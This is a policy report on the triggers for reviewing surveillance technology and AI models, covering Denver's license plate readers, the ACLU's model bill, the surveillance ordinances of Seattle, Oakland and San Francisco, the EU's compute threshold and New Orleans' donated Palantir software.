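# When AI oversight should begin: review before funding, acquisition, training or deployment

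## What sets off a review, and when it can happen

Many rules on artificial intelligence require a review, meaning an examination of a system by someone other than the people who want it. Whoever writes such a rule has to choose a trigger, the event that makes the review mandatory. A city council may choose the moment when the police department applies for a grant to buy cameras, or the moment it signs a contract. A national legislature may choose the start of a large training run, or the day a company offers the finished model to the public. The choice affects how much reviewers can know about a system and how much they can still change. It also leaves some systems out, because a tool can reach its users without the chosen event ever happening.

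Denver's city council must approve any city contract over $500,000, according to the television station Denver7, so a free contract for police cameras needs no vote, however many cameras it covers. In 2024 the city began a pilot with 111 automated license plate readers (ALPRs) from the company Flock Safety. These cameras record the plates of passing vehicles and check them against lists, for example of stolen cars. In May 2025 the council rejected a two-year, $666,000 extension 12–0. By then the mayor's administration had dropped its support and was itself asking for a no vote, according to Axios' *Denver's controversial license plate reader extension rejected* (2025). The cameras stayed up. That summer the mayor's office approved a new contract for just under $500,000, and in October it extended the arrangement by five months at no charge. The council voted on neither, as Government Technology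 reported in *Denver Mayor Extends City's Use of Flock License Plate Readers*.

The October deal contained new terms. Flock agreed to pay $100,000 each time it shared Denver's data with federal agencies, and Councilman Kevin Flynn said the added safeguards satisfied him. CBS News' *Some on the Denver City Council upset* reported that several of his colleagues objected to having had no vote. The Denver Gazette's *Council panel insists on more robust discussion on Denver's Flock dealings* (2025) reported that a council committee asked for the city's surveillance task force to get more say. The council did vote on the next contract, and in March 2026 it approved, 7–6, a one-year, $150,000 deal for 50 cameras from Axon, a competitor. Flock's cameras came down the same day, according to the Denver Gazette's *Denver Council narrowly approves deal with Axon* (2026).

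### Event, scope and consequence

A trigger has three parts. The event is an action, such as filing a grant application, signing a contract or starting a training run. The test of scope determines whether the system is covered, usually by its price, its type or the computing power behind it. The consequence is what must follow, which may be a notice to an authority, a published assessment, or a decision by a body that can refuse. In Denver, the event was a contract, the test was a price above $500,000 and the consequence was a council vote. The free extension was also a contract, but it didn't meet the test of scope because it had no price.

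The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organization, has drafted a model city law that defines the three parts quite differently. *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024) requires a city department to get the council's approval before it applies for a grant or accepts donated equipment. The department needs approval again before it acquires or borrows a tool, "whether or not that acquisition is made through the exchange of monies", and before it puts the tool to a new purpose or agrees to share it. The scope is surveillance technology at any price. The consequence is that the department must publish an impact report and a use policy at least 21 days before a public hearing, and the council may approve only if it finds that the benefits outweigh the costs and that the plan will safeguard civil liberties.

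The same bill also covers tools already in use. A department must stop using a tool if the council has not approved it within 180 days of the department's submission, so the use ends even if the council does nothing. In Denver, by contrast, the cameras kept running after a unanimous no vote.

Every test for what needs review misses something. Price is easy to check, but the vendor sets it. A draft ordinance from the City of Little Rock, Arkansas, would send technology purchases of $50,000 or more to the city's board and leave anything cheaper to the city manager. A test by product type avoids that problem, but someone has to decide whether a given product belongs to the type. San Diego has a surveillance review process, yet its police signed a one-year contract for a Flock platform called Nova without going through it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the police said that the platform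 was exempt, that they had not used it, and that they no longer planned to.

Austin's council also based its test on the type of technology. It ordered new rules in February 2026 with the City of Austin's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026). In April it voted 10–0 to pass an ordinance on how any city department adopts, acquires, deploys and uses surveillance technology, according to the council-tracking site Y'ALL, City Hall (2026). The European Union uses computing power as its test for AI models. Its law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to a statement by drafters of the EU's code of practice, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute hosts on its website about the law.

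Consequences vary just as widely. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers who sign that code have to submit a safety report on a model before they release it. They are also supposed to hold the model back until its risks are acceptable. But CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that developers decide for themselves what level is acceptable, though they have to set it in advance. The code therefore gives outsiders a report but leaves the release decision to the developer, whereas a council that receives a document under the ACLU's bill can refuse approval.

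### Two sequences of stages

Most of the older rules on public technology are procurement rules, which govern how a government body buys goods and services. Acquisition is broader and covers any way of getting the right to use a system, including gifts, loans, trials and shared access. In many places, police can try out a system without the approval from outside the department that a purchase would require, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that campaigns against such arrangements.

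An agency usually applies for funds, obtains a tool, tries it, uses it routinely and then expands its use, but agencies don't always follow this order. EFF reports that police in Fall River, Massachusetts, decided against paying $90,000 a year for ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire, but kept using it because the company supplied it free. A pilot of traffic cameras on real streets is also deployment, even if it is called a test in the contract, because the cameras record real drivers from the first day.

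Companies that build frontier models follow the other sequence. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, able to do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or writing software. Developers train a model by running very large amounts of data through it on specialized chips, and the model picks up patterns from the data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The EU's figure of 10^25 is ten trillion trillion of them. People easily confuse this total with the speed of the chips, which is measured in operations per second. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, puts the current cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

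A developer plans a model, trains it, uses it inside the company, releases it and updates it. The EU's code attaches some duty to most of these steps. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the code calls for lighter evaluations at "trigger points" from conception, through training, to after release, and for a full risk assessment just before the model goes on the market. Updates count as a separate stage because a model can improve after its first training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent gains have come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after that training, and from extra computing power when the model is used.

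| Public agency | What a reviewer can examine | Developer | What a reviewer can examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies for funds | The application; a product already on sale | Plans a model | A design and a computing budget |
| Obtains the tool | Contract and data-sharing terms | Trains it | Partly trained versions |
| Tries it | First results on real people | Uses it internally | The finished model at work in the company |
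| Uses it | Case records and complaints | Releases it | Test results, then the public's experience |
| Expands its use | The record of the earlier use | Updates it | Incident reports and new tests |

The rows match only in their order. An agency's tool usually exists before the agency asks for money, and often other cities have used it for years, so reviewers have something to examine even at a very early stage. A model does not exist at the planning stage, so nobody can test it then. Even a finished model is hard to judge before deployment, partly because new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. Test results before deployment also do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evaluation gap".

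### Collingridge's dilemma

The best-known argument against assuming that it is cautious to put every trigger in the first row comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that people can control a technology in its early stages but do not yet know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his statement that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes him on the later stage, when the harms are apparent but "control has become costly and slow".

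*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) explains that the argument rests on claims about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. Knowledge comes late because a technology's effects depend on what people do with it once they have it. The power to act declines through what Collingridge called entrenchment, in which other technologies and habits come to depend on the new one until removing it means changing them too. Knowledge can grow and power can decline during a single pilot. By October 2025, Denver officials credited the Flock cameras with 352 arrests and the recovery of 250 stolen vehicles. Those figures could not have existed before the cameras went up, and they also gave the city a reason to keep the cameras. Liebert and Schmidt observe that Collingridge was not very specific about what "early" and "late" mean, but anyone writing a trigger for review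 has to be specific about when it applies.

On Genus and Stirling's account, Collingridge's response to the problem was to favor decisions that people can correct. He advised keeping several options open, preferring low fixed costs, and choosing technologies where mistakes show quickly and cost little to undo. He distrusted projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialized infrastructure. A frontier model has at least the heavy capital costs. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it also cannot recall the copies, so nobody can undo the release.

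A short free trial, on the other hand, seems to be what Collingridge recommended, because it is small and cheap, produces knowledge, and lets the agency return the equipment. It is probably the best case for letting agencies try tools without prior approval, provided they can actually stop using them. EFF argues that they often cannot, because free access turns into subscriptions and running costs once police and prosecutors rely on a system. In Sumner, Washington, a $50,000 grant covered the first year of a Flock system, after which the city owed roughly $39,000 a year.

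Rules can become entrenched as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may lock in measures that do not work, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Legislatures also move more slowly than the technology. Legal scholars call this the "pacing problem", and *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) treats it as compounding Collingridge's dilemma.

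The legal scholar Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the record since the 1970s refutes the dilemma in its stark form, because industrial democracies have brought many technological risks under control. A new technology may cause a familiar kind of harm. For example, a new factory process may emit a pollutant whose effects regulators know before the factory opens. In other cases, control was strong even though knowledge was poor. Civil aviation has few operators, standardized designs and layers of backup, and almost nobody opposes strict safety rules for it. In the 1970s, biologists feared that recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together in the laboratory, might escape and spread. The research stopped under a moratorium while experts assessed the danger, then resumed under tighter laboratory rules. Parson grants that this last kind of success might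 have been luck.

So the dilemma is a matter of degree. Parson says it is worst where the mechanism of harm is newly discovered, where the harm depends mostly on how people and governments respond to the technology, and where the technology is so loosely defined that any legal boundary around it will include too much or too little. Parson lists artificial intelligence among the loosely defined technologies. But that label covers very different things, and the dilemma is probably not equally severe for the two sequences of stages. Before they voted in May 2025, Denver's council members could name the danger that worried them, which was location data reaching immigration authorities. They could not know who would actually search the data, which is also a kind of uncertainty that Parson lists as difficult. Reviewers of a frontier model may not know at the outset what it will be able to do.

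Parson favors acting earlier and on weaker evidence in the difficult cases, if necessary by restricting research itself, provided officials can tighten or loosen the controls as they learn. Such a system would shift authority from elected bodies to technical ones, which Parson acknowledges is a real drawback.

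## Federal grants: Seattle, Oakland, San Diego and the ordinances that followed

People outside a police department could first examine a tool when the department applies for funds to buy it, and American police often get those funds from the federal government. Among the main federal programs, the Urban Areas Security Initiative, which helps large cities prepare for terrorism, awarded $8.4 billion between 2003 and 2014, and a port security program awarded nearly $2.9 billion, according to the legal scholar Catherine Crump's *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (2016). Only part of this money went to surveillance, and few programs record how much. A Justice Department program that does keep such records reported that 113 state and local governments used its grants to buy license plate readers in the 2012 program year.

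Crump traced federal grants in Seattle, Oakland and San Diego. No federal law or regulation governing the grants required local elected officials to take part in the decision. Crump chose these cities because journalists or nonprofits had exposed a controversial tool in each, and because the records were unusually complete. The cases can therefore illustrate how local control fails, but can't be used to estimate how often.

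### Seattle's drone

In 2008 Seattle's city council authorized its police chief to accept about $3.6 million from the Urban Areas Security Initiative. The ordinance described the money as training for first responders and did not mention drones. Two years later the police spent about $82,500 of the grant on a drone. Council members found out from the news in the spring of 2012, after EFF sued the Federal Aviation Administration for records of drone flights and the agency released a list of authorized users. "We didn't even know we owned drones," Councilmember Nick Licata recalled. Someone then told the members that they had approved the drone, which was true only in the sense that they had voted on a sum of money and a general purpose.

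The drone was a noisy miniature helicopter that could fly for about ten minutes. The police chief offered to write a policy for its use but said nothing about bringing the policy to the council. The state branch of the ACLU would have accepted a drone with rules attached, but many residents wanted no drone at all. The mayor ended the program in February 2013, a day after a heated hearing on a bill to regulate the drone.

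Seattle's second grant shows that a council can fail to control a tool even when it knows roughly what the money is for. In May 2012, at the same committee meeting where members complained about the drone, police officials proposed building a wireless network with nearly $5 million in port security money. It would keep emergency workers in contact if cell phone service failed and connect 30 cameras. They said the cameras would watch port facilities and the shoreline, and the council approved the grant unanimously. The police also put cameras in parts of downtown where many people lived and there were no port facilities. Then a television station reported that the network could track anyone carrying a Wi-Fi device. By March 2014 the new mayor, Ed Murray, did not expect the city to switch the network on for a long time, if ever. Murray said that when federal money is available, "we go after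 the money", perhaps without considering whether the city wants the equipment.

### Oakland's data integration center

Oakland's staff were more open with their council. In 2009 they prepared an application with the Port of Oakland for a Domain Awareness Center, which would combine feeds from existing cameras and sensors. The idea seems to have come from the grant program. Federal administrators had announced that they would favor regional coordination, and Crump concludes that the city shaped its proposal to fit. Three days before the deadline, staff sent the council a memorandum that described the plan, including the aim of an eventual citywide system, but did not ask for approval.

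They asked for the council's approval in July 2010, when they had $2.9 million to accept. The public safety committee agreed in less than two minutes and asked no questions. The full council then passed the item with 64 others on its consent calendar, a list of uncontroversial matters approved in a single vote. The item drew no public comment or newspaper coverage.

Three years later staff requested up to $2 million more, mainly to connect additional data sources. Councilmember Dan Kalb asked whether the cameras were all on port property. The city's emergency manager replied that the center would also include any cameras the city already had. Residents noticed the exchange, and about a dozen spoke against the center at the next council meeting. Fifty came two weeks later, and 149 asked to speak at a meeting in March 2014. Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency, which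 had begun only weeks before the July 2013 votes, probably contributed to the opposition.

The council accepted the second grant despite the opposition. Councilmember Libby Schaaf warned that the city might lose the money if the council refused it that night. The council required a privacy policy, among other conditions, but staff had not written one when the project came back the following January. In March 2014 a closely divided council confined the center to the port and had staff disconnect forty traffic cameras. It also required its own approval for any new capability. A task force of residents then met dozens of times with staff and wrote a privacy policy, which the council adopted unanimously in 2015. The next year, the city turned the task force into a permanent Privacy Advisory Commission.

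### San Diego's facial recognition

San Diego's grant never went before a city council. The applicant was the Automated Regional Justice Information System (ARJIS), which shares data among 82 law enforcement agencies. It belongs to SANDAG, an association of nineteen local governments that mostly plans roads and housing. In 2007 the Justice Department gave ARJIS $418,000 to develop facial recognition for officers on patrol. An officer would photograph someone with a tablet, and the software would compare the picture with local booking photos and return up to ten possible matches.

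ARJIS apparently put the system into use in 2011. Crump describes no vote on it by SANDAG's elected board before the public learned of it. The board's public safety committee heard a presentation in January 2013, when officers already had the tablets. Police and other unelected officials held nine of that committee's fifteen votes, and a subcommittee made up almost entirely of law enforcement officers held the real authority. When EFF and the Center for Investigative Reporting revealed the program in November 2013, 25 agencies were using it. Board members said they had been only dimly aware of the program.

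The board then ordered a review and adopted one of its recommendations in full, requiring ARJIS to get the board's approval before applying for any federal grant. The review also proposed giving elected officials a 6–5 majority on the committee, but police chiefs objected and the board settled on a 6–6 split. In February 2015 the board adopted a policy that limited facial recognition mainly to people whom officers had lawfully detained and could not otherwise identify, and required the photos officers took to be deleted within 24 hours. By then the system had about 800 registered users. Officials had little reason to abandon a tool that police liked and that had drawn no crowds at meetings, so the late review led to rules for using the tool but left it in place.

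### What a grant leaves to decide

A council has fewer options when it votes on accepting a grant than when it votes on applying for one. Crump argues that before the city applies, officials can suggest a different tool, such as a red light camera instead of a surveillance camera, or drop the idea. After an award, they can only accept or refuse the money, because the federal agency has funded a specific project. Refusing also does not free the money for something the city wants more. Crump expects councils short of cash to hesitate before rejecting free equipment, even when it suits the city badly.

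Staff can narrow the options before anyone applies for a grant by fitting a project to what the program will pay for, as happened in Oakland. Vendors now help with this. EFF reports that Flock Safety and Lexipol, a company that writes policies for police, help departments find grants for license plate readers and tailor their applications. Motorola Solutions advertises which federal programs will cover its video systems. If a council first sees the proposal after the award, the department may already have settled on a product.

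A grant's official purpose can also obscure what technology it funds. In 2013 Tacoma, Washington, accepted about $190,000 in port security money to update a device for use against improvised explosives. The council's minutes did not name the device, but a newspaper later identified it as a cell-site simulator, which collects data from nearby phones by imitating a cell tower. Records that Crump cites show that it was used 168 times in investigations of crimes ranging from murder to the theft of a city laptop, but never to detect a bomb.

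Councils can also easily miss later costs. Sumner's $50,000 grant for Flock cameras covered installation and the first year's service, according to EFF. The city then pays roughly $39,000 a year, so its spending exceeds the grant during the third year. Over five years the system costs about $206,000, of which the city pays $156,000, or three-quarters. A council that votes only on accepting the grant is therefore considering the smaller part of the cost. The annual fee may not come before elected officials either, since $39,000 would fall below a threshold like the $50,000 in Little Rock's draft ordinance.

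Still, accepting a grant did not bind Seattle or Oakland permanently. Seattle gave up both its drone and its network, and Oakland cut its center back to the port after years of work. But these reversals took intense public opposition, which San Diego never had. The three cases also do not prove that an earlier vote would have gone better, because officials in all three cities applied without first asking for approval. The closest thing to a test was Oakland's 2009 memorandum, which described the project to the council before the application was submitted and drew no reaction. Elected officials need time and some understanding of the technology to use an early vote well, and Oakland's council had sixty-five items to approve at once.

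### Moving the trigger earlier

Seattle's council responded to its two disputes with the country's first surveillance ordinance, a local law requiring elected officials to approve surveillance technology before an agency gets or uses it. *Ordinance No. 124142* (2013) required departments to get approval before acquiring surveillance equipment and to have its operating rules approved before installing it. More than two years later, the police had not asked the council to approve any acquisitions. Crump could not tell whether the law had restrained them or they were relying on its exceptions, one of which covered temporary use in a criminal investigation. Doug Klunder, a lawyer for the state ACLU, thought the law had kept the waterfront network from coming back.

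Another gap in the 2013 law was that it covered only equipment. In 2016 residents learned that Seattle's police had obtained Geofeedia and Babel Street, two software tools for monitoring social media. The Seattle City Council replaced the law with *Ordinance 125376* (2017), which covers software and defines "acquire" as "to obtain, purchase, lease, rent, borrow, create, develop, or accept a grant", even "without exchange of consideration, monies, or fees". Accepting a grant for a tool therefore counts as acquiring it and requires the council to first approve a public report on the tool's effects, but the definition does not include applying for the grant.

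Other cities start oversight earlier, before a department seeks money. Under the San Francisco Administrative Code, a department must have a policy approved by the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, before "applying for a grant" or accepting "public or private in-kind or other donations". The ACLU bill also requires approval before grant applications, and before "soliciting proposals" from vendors. Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) requires staff to notify the chair of the Privacy Advisory Commission before "seeking or soliciting funds", and the commission discusses the request at its next meeting. The council votes later, before the city accepts the money.

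| Event | ACLU bill | Seattle City Council, 2017 | Oakland City Council, 2021 | San Francisco Administrative Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applying for a grant | Council approval | Not listed | Notice to privacy commission | Board approval |
| Accepting a grant or donation | Council approval | Council approval | Council approval | Board approval |
| Getting a tool without payment | Council approval | Council approval | Council approval | Board approval, except for police |
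| Using a tool in a new way | Council approval | Council approval if the change is material | Council approval | Board approval, except for police |

All four texts cover free trials, though none of these clauses uses the term. Under the ACLU bill and the Seattle and San Francisco laws, a department that tries a vendor's cameras for a month without paying has borrowed them. Under Oakland's law, it has obtained them "without the exchange of monies or consideration". The exception in San Francisco is recent and came from a ballot measure.

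The clauses on new uses apply when a tool or its use changes after the vote. Oakland City Council requires approval to use a tool "for a purpose, in a manner, or in a location not previously approved". A rule like this would have required approval for Seattle's downtown cameras if the council had first approved them only for the port. Seattle City Council lets departments install routine patches freely but requires an updated report for an upgrade that materially increases what a tool can record.

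An early vote helps only if officials know what they are voting on. Seattle's report must state what a tool will cost to run and who might pay for it, including any vendor or government body that offers it free or at a subsidized price. In Sumner, such a report would have shown the $39,000 alongside the $50,000. It must also describe capabilities that the department doesn't plan to use, which on the waterfront would have included tracking phones. Oakland's report must cover alternatives and other governments' experience with the tool. These requirements address the failures in Crump's cases fairly directly, although officials may still not read the reports.

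### Tools already in use

Each of these cities already had dozens of surveillance tools when its ordinance passed, and the councils had to decide whether departments could keep using them. The ACLU bill gives departments 120 days to start the approval process and ends the use if the council does not approve it in time. Seattle, Oakland and San Francisco were more lenient and let departments continue while they waited for a decision.

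San Francisco's record is the best documented. Its 2019 ordinance gave departments until late December of that year to submit a policy for every tool they already used. The supervisors did not adopt the first policy until July 2021. By August 2024 the city had 53, according to *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the office of the Controller, the city's chief financial officer. But when the audit came out in October 2025, 31 tools that were in use in 2019 still had no approved policy, and 22 of them belonged to the police. The city committee that guided the process blamed the delays on the number of policies, limited staff and the need for legal review. No office was responsible for checking whether departments complied.

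The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024) removed the 180-day deadline for submitting policies on existing tools but kept the clause that lets departments use those tools until the board acts. It also reduced regular reports on approved tools from once a year to once every two years.

Seattle finished more of its reviews. Its ordinance required departments to submit at least one existing tool a month to the council for review, starting by early 2018. The City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* lists five groups of final reports, and the council approved them all. That could mean the tools were acceptable, or that a council finds it hard to take away something the police already use. Critics suspected that the city was not listening. The chief technology officer left a community working group's recommendations out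 of a letter to the council, saying that police policy or the reports already dealt with them. A security researcher who had followed the meetings for years said in South Seattle Emerald's *Seattle Has Ignored Concerns Over SPD Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023) that only one councilmember raised the omission.

Oakland tried to keep its reviews from stalling. Its privacy commission ranks existing tools by their potential effect on civil liberties, and staff submit at least one a month, starting with the highest ranked. If the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days, staff can go directly to the council. If the council then fails to approve the tool within four meetings, the city must stop using it. This default is like the ACLU's, and it means a department gains nothing when both bodies fail to act.

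San Francisco's audit also points to a weakness in the early trigger for new tools. Before buying information technology, a department must certify to the city's contracting office that it has checked whether the surveillance law applies. A separate section of the San Francisco Administrative Code requires a department seeking money for surveillance technology to attach an approved policy to its budget request. Because both checks depend on spending, a donated or borrowed tool may never go through either, even though the law requires the same approval for it. The city therefore relies more heavily on the department to report such a tool.

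Departments also have an incentive to argue that a product is not surveillance technology. San Diego's police, as described earlier, considered Flock's Nova platform exempt from that city's review. Seattle's council can overrule such decisions, and each quarter the city's chief technology officer gives it a list of every technology that city staff have assessed, with reasons. Enforcement after the fact is another safeguard. The ACLU bill would let any person sue over a violation and make the city delete data collected without approval. Oakland lets people subjected to unapproved surveillance claim at least $1,000. Such penalties may give a department a reason to report a free tool that no purchasing officer will see, but they apply only if someone discovers the violation.

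### Proposition E and the case for speed

In March 2024 San Francisco's voters passed Proposition E, which delayed the review of new police surveillance tools. The police can acquire and use a tool first and submit a policy for it within one year. They can keep using it after that "unless the Board adopts an ordinance that disapproves the Policy". EFF dates the vote to March 2025, but the history note in the San Francisco Administrative Code gives March 5, 2024, and the city Controller's Office also places it in March 2024.

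The police thus have a year to submit paperwork, but the supervisors have no deadline to decide. Before Proposition E, the police generally needed the supervisors' approval to start using a new tool, whereas now they can keep using it until the supervisors vote against it. The new clause mentions acquiring and using a tool but not applying for grants or accepting donations, so it is unclear how much those triggers still restrain the police. This matters in practice because Chris Larsen, a billionaire who backed the measure, has since given $9.4 million for a police surveillance center, according to EFF.

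The argument for letting the police move first rests partly on expertise. Crump reports that in the dispute over SANDAG's committee, Chula Vista's police chief, David Bejarano, told the board that law enforcement had "hundreds of years of experience" to draw on. Elected officials in Crump's cases did not do well even when they had information, and Oakland's council approved a surveillance center without asking a question.

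San Francisco's record also supports the case for speed. A department that waited for the first approved policies would have waited two years. The San Francisco Controller's Office found that the law requires the same approval process for every covered use, whatever the risk to privacy, and that the city may be wasting effort on harmless ones. Grant deadlines can also leave too little time for review. In Oakland, staff sent their memorandum to the council only three days before the application was due, so the ACLU bill's 21 days of public notice would not have fit.

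Emergencies are a weak reason for removing prior approval, because the ordinances already make exceptions for them. Seattle lets departments acquire a tool without approval when someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, if they stop using it once the danger has passed. Oakland has a similar exception and generally requires staff to return the tool within seven days. Outside emergencies, the police in Crump's cases were rarely in a hurry. Seattle's drone arrived two years after the grant, and San Diego's facial recognition took about four years to reach officers, so a hearing in the meantime would have delayed neither by much. Crump also thinks secrecy may have doomed programs that could have survived an open debate.

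Grant deadlines are a better objection to early review, but a city can accommodate them without giving it up. SANDAG set up a faster procedure for urgent applications when it began requiring board approval. In Oakland, notifying the commission lets someone outside the department discuss an application while the city can still change it, and the council votes later. By then the city has already won the award, which puts some pressure on the council to approve it, so the notice is useful only if the commission has enough time to object.

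San Jose addresses long waits more directly than Proposition E does. It sorts tools by their risk to privacy, adds public comment and monitoring as the risk rises, and sends only high-risk uses to its city council. The San Francisco Controller's Office recommended that San Francisco explore a similar system. Someone still has to assign the risk level, and a department would presumably prefer a low one. But this approach speeds up low-risk cases and keeps prior approval for the tools most likely to do harm. Proposition E's rules depend instead on who is using the tool, so the police can start using a high-risk system without a vote while another department may still have to wait for a harmless one.

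Since March 2025, amendments passed by the San Francisco Board of Supervisors have required city staff to publish a count every six months of the tools that police are using under the Proposition E clause. The supervisors can see from the count how many tools are waiting for a policy, but to stop any of them they have to pass an ordinance against a system that officers are already using.

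## Donated software: New Orleans and Palantir

If a city reviews software only when it approves a grant or pays a bill, donated software may never be reviewed. On February 23, 2012, Mayor Mitch Landrieu of New Orleans signed an agreement for the city to use software for free from Palantir Technologies, a data-analysis company that began with funding from the CIA's venture capital firm. The agreement lasted six years. Key members of the city council first heard of it from the journalist Ali Winston, whose investigation The Verge and Type Investigations (2018) published in February 2018.

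James Carville, a political consultant who lived in the city, told Winston that the project was entirely his idea. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had mentioned wanting to do charitable work, and Carville suggested addressing the city's murder rate. Palantir was already giving nonprofits the same software it sold to businesses, through a program that *Palantir Philanthropy Engineering* (Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray, 2015) describes. Carville was also a paid adviser to Palantir. Winston traces Carville's involvement with the company to at least 2011, while Government Technology's *Controversial Policing Software Draws Criticism in New Orleans* reports that he became a paid consultant after making the introduction.

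### What the software did with police data

The department's records sat in 16 separate databases, according to Jeff Asher, the first analyst to use the software extensively. Palantir's platform let an analyst search them together. It combined emergency calls, police reports, ballistics, jail bookings, parole records, a gang database and field interview cards, which officers filled out after encounters with residents even when they made no arrest. Officers completed more than 70,000 of these cards in 2011 and 2012. An analyst could type in a nickname or part of a license plate and see which people, cars and addresses were linked to it.

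After a shooting, analysts used the software to chart the victim's and suspects' relationships for detectives. They also used it to trace the connections of people already involved in shootings, and drew up a list of about 3,900 residents, 1% of the population, whom they considered most likely to shoot someone or be shot. The city used the software's results to help choose people for "call-ins", meetings where officials offered job training and other help to people on parole or probation, and threatened them with prosecution if they offended again.

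Palantir's white paper *NOLA Murder Reduction* claims that analysts could identify 35 to 50% of likely shooting victims from the list. A table in the same paper gives a lower figure, 26%, for a smaller group of 2,916 people, which included 38 of the 146 people shot dead in 2014. The table counts only deaths, which may explain part of the gap. People in the group were about 45 times as likely to be shot dead as other residents, but almost 99% of the group were not killed that year.

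Few participants got much help from the program, which the city presented as a public health approach to murder. Of the 308 people who attended call-ins through March 2017, seven completed vocational training and 32 found work at some point through referrals, according to Winston. In the 16 months after the city set up a gang unit in November 2012, prosecutors indicted 83 alleged gang members.

### Why the gift needed no review

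When a police department buys software, it normally asks for money in a budget, which council members can question. It then invites bids, so competitors and the public learn what it wants, and signs a contract, which in some cities needs a council vote. These steps apply only when the city spends money. Palantir charged nothing, so the agreement did not go through public procurement or appear in a budget. Landrieu's office said the agreement did not need the council's approval because no money changed hands.

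In other respects the gift worked like a purchase. Police and prosecutors gained a new way to search records, and Palantir gained access to city data. Winston reports that the company used this data to train its software to forecast crime. In January 2013 the city also let Palantir use the police department's account with Accurint, a commercial database of public records, addresses and phone numbers. Palantir later cited its "proven outcomes" in New Orleans when it tried, unsuccessfully, to sell Chicago's police a $3 million package.

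Even if New Orleans had paid for the software, the council might not have voted on it. The ACLU's Jay Stanley assumed that a purchase would have needed the council's approval (Stanley (2018), in *New Orleans Program Offers Lessons In Pitfalls Of Predictive Policing*), but Winston reports that New Orleans has a strong-mayor government in which the council cannot approve or reject police contracts. If so, council members would have known about a purchase and could have asked about it, but could not have stopped it. Council President Jason Williams said that nobody on the council would have been aware of the program because it was not part of "any of our budget allocations or our oversight".

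### Who knew, and how officials defended it

Palantir and city officials did mention the program in public. Carville praised it on a California radio station in 2014, and the company described it in its 2015 philanthropy report. Stanley had heard a presentation about it at a conference and concedes that it "was actually not a secret". In January 2017 someone asked the police for all their Palantir contracts, but the request page (Harris, 2017, in *Palantir Technologies reports and documents*) shows only an automatic reply directing the sender to another website.

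Yet the chair of the council's criminal justice committee had never heard of the program. Neither had two University of Cincinnati professors who had evaluated the city's violence strategy and helped design the gang database that supplied data to the software. Stanley argues that council members are too busy to learn about such tools from specialist conferences, so a city needs a regular process that presents each tool to them. That seems right, because scattered publicity gave nobody outside the program a reason or a set time to examine it.

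City officials and Palantir disputed much of Winston's account. Police said they had not used the program to search social media. Courtney Bowman, a civil liberties engineer at Palantir, told Stanley that there was no bulk collection of social media data and no machine learning or opaque algorithm. Palantir's list of its primary data sources includes no social media, which supports the claims about social media. Bowman had also warned a police analyst in 2016 against ranking gang members by score, which the analyst had done in a separate spreadsheet. The software logged its users' activity, and the agreement barred both sides from sharing the data except under a court order or, in broad terms, for promotion.

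The defense is weaker on whether anyone acted on the forecasts. Jessica Saunders, a researcher at RAND, defines predictive policing as forecasting where crime will happen or who will be involved, and then acting on the forecast. She said that if police did nothing with their risk assessments, the work was "more of an academic exercise". One former analyst said that little was done with the assessments. But Palantir's white paper says staff manually screened the software's results when using them to pick people for call-ins, so the city did act on them.

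The safeguards were also internal. The mayor's office decided who could use the software, with approval from the agencies that supplied the data. These controls may have prevented some misuse, but they did not let anyone outside the arrangement decide whether the city should have the software.

### The end of the agreement

The agreement's third extension expired on February 21, 2018, six days before Winston's article appeared. On March 14 the mayor's office said that it would not renew the agreement and that the police no longer used the software day to day. The analyst who ran the software had left in January, and the department had not hired a replacement. The publicity may have prevented a fourth extension, but the software was already falling out of use, so the case is weak evidence that publicity alone can end a program.

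The lack of disclosure also affected criminal cases. In one gang trial, the government gave the defense more than 60,000 pages of evidence, none of which mentioned Palantir. Kentrell Hickerson, who had been convicted in another gang case, argued that prosecutors had withheld information that might have helped him. The district attorney's office replied that the software had played no role in his prosecution, according to a follow-up in Type Investigations (2018). Hickerson's lawyer said a prosecutor had admitted in court to being an "end user" of it. A judge later allowed subpoenas for the city's records.

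Landrieu's successor, LaToya Cantrell, did not revive the Palantir agreement, but her administration began work on another list of high-risk residents, this time meant for social services. The criminologist hired to build it suggested meeting with residents "rather than repeat Palantir". A member of the mayor's advisory council replied that this sounded like "a potentially VERY time intensive and painful process", according to emails in The Lens' *Months after end of ‘predictive policing’ contract* (2018).

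### Police foundations

Palantir gave its software directly to the city of New Orleans. Elsewhere, police get gifts through police foundations, private charities that raise money for a department. The news organization ProPublica reported in 2014 that Los Angeles police had obtained Palantir's software this way. Buying it with city money would have taken a year and required public meetings and city council approval. Instead, at the police chief's request, the Los Angeles Police Foundation got $200,000 from the retailer Target in 2007, bought the software and donated it.

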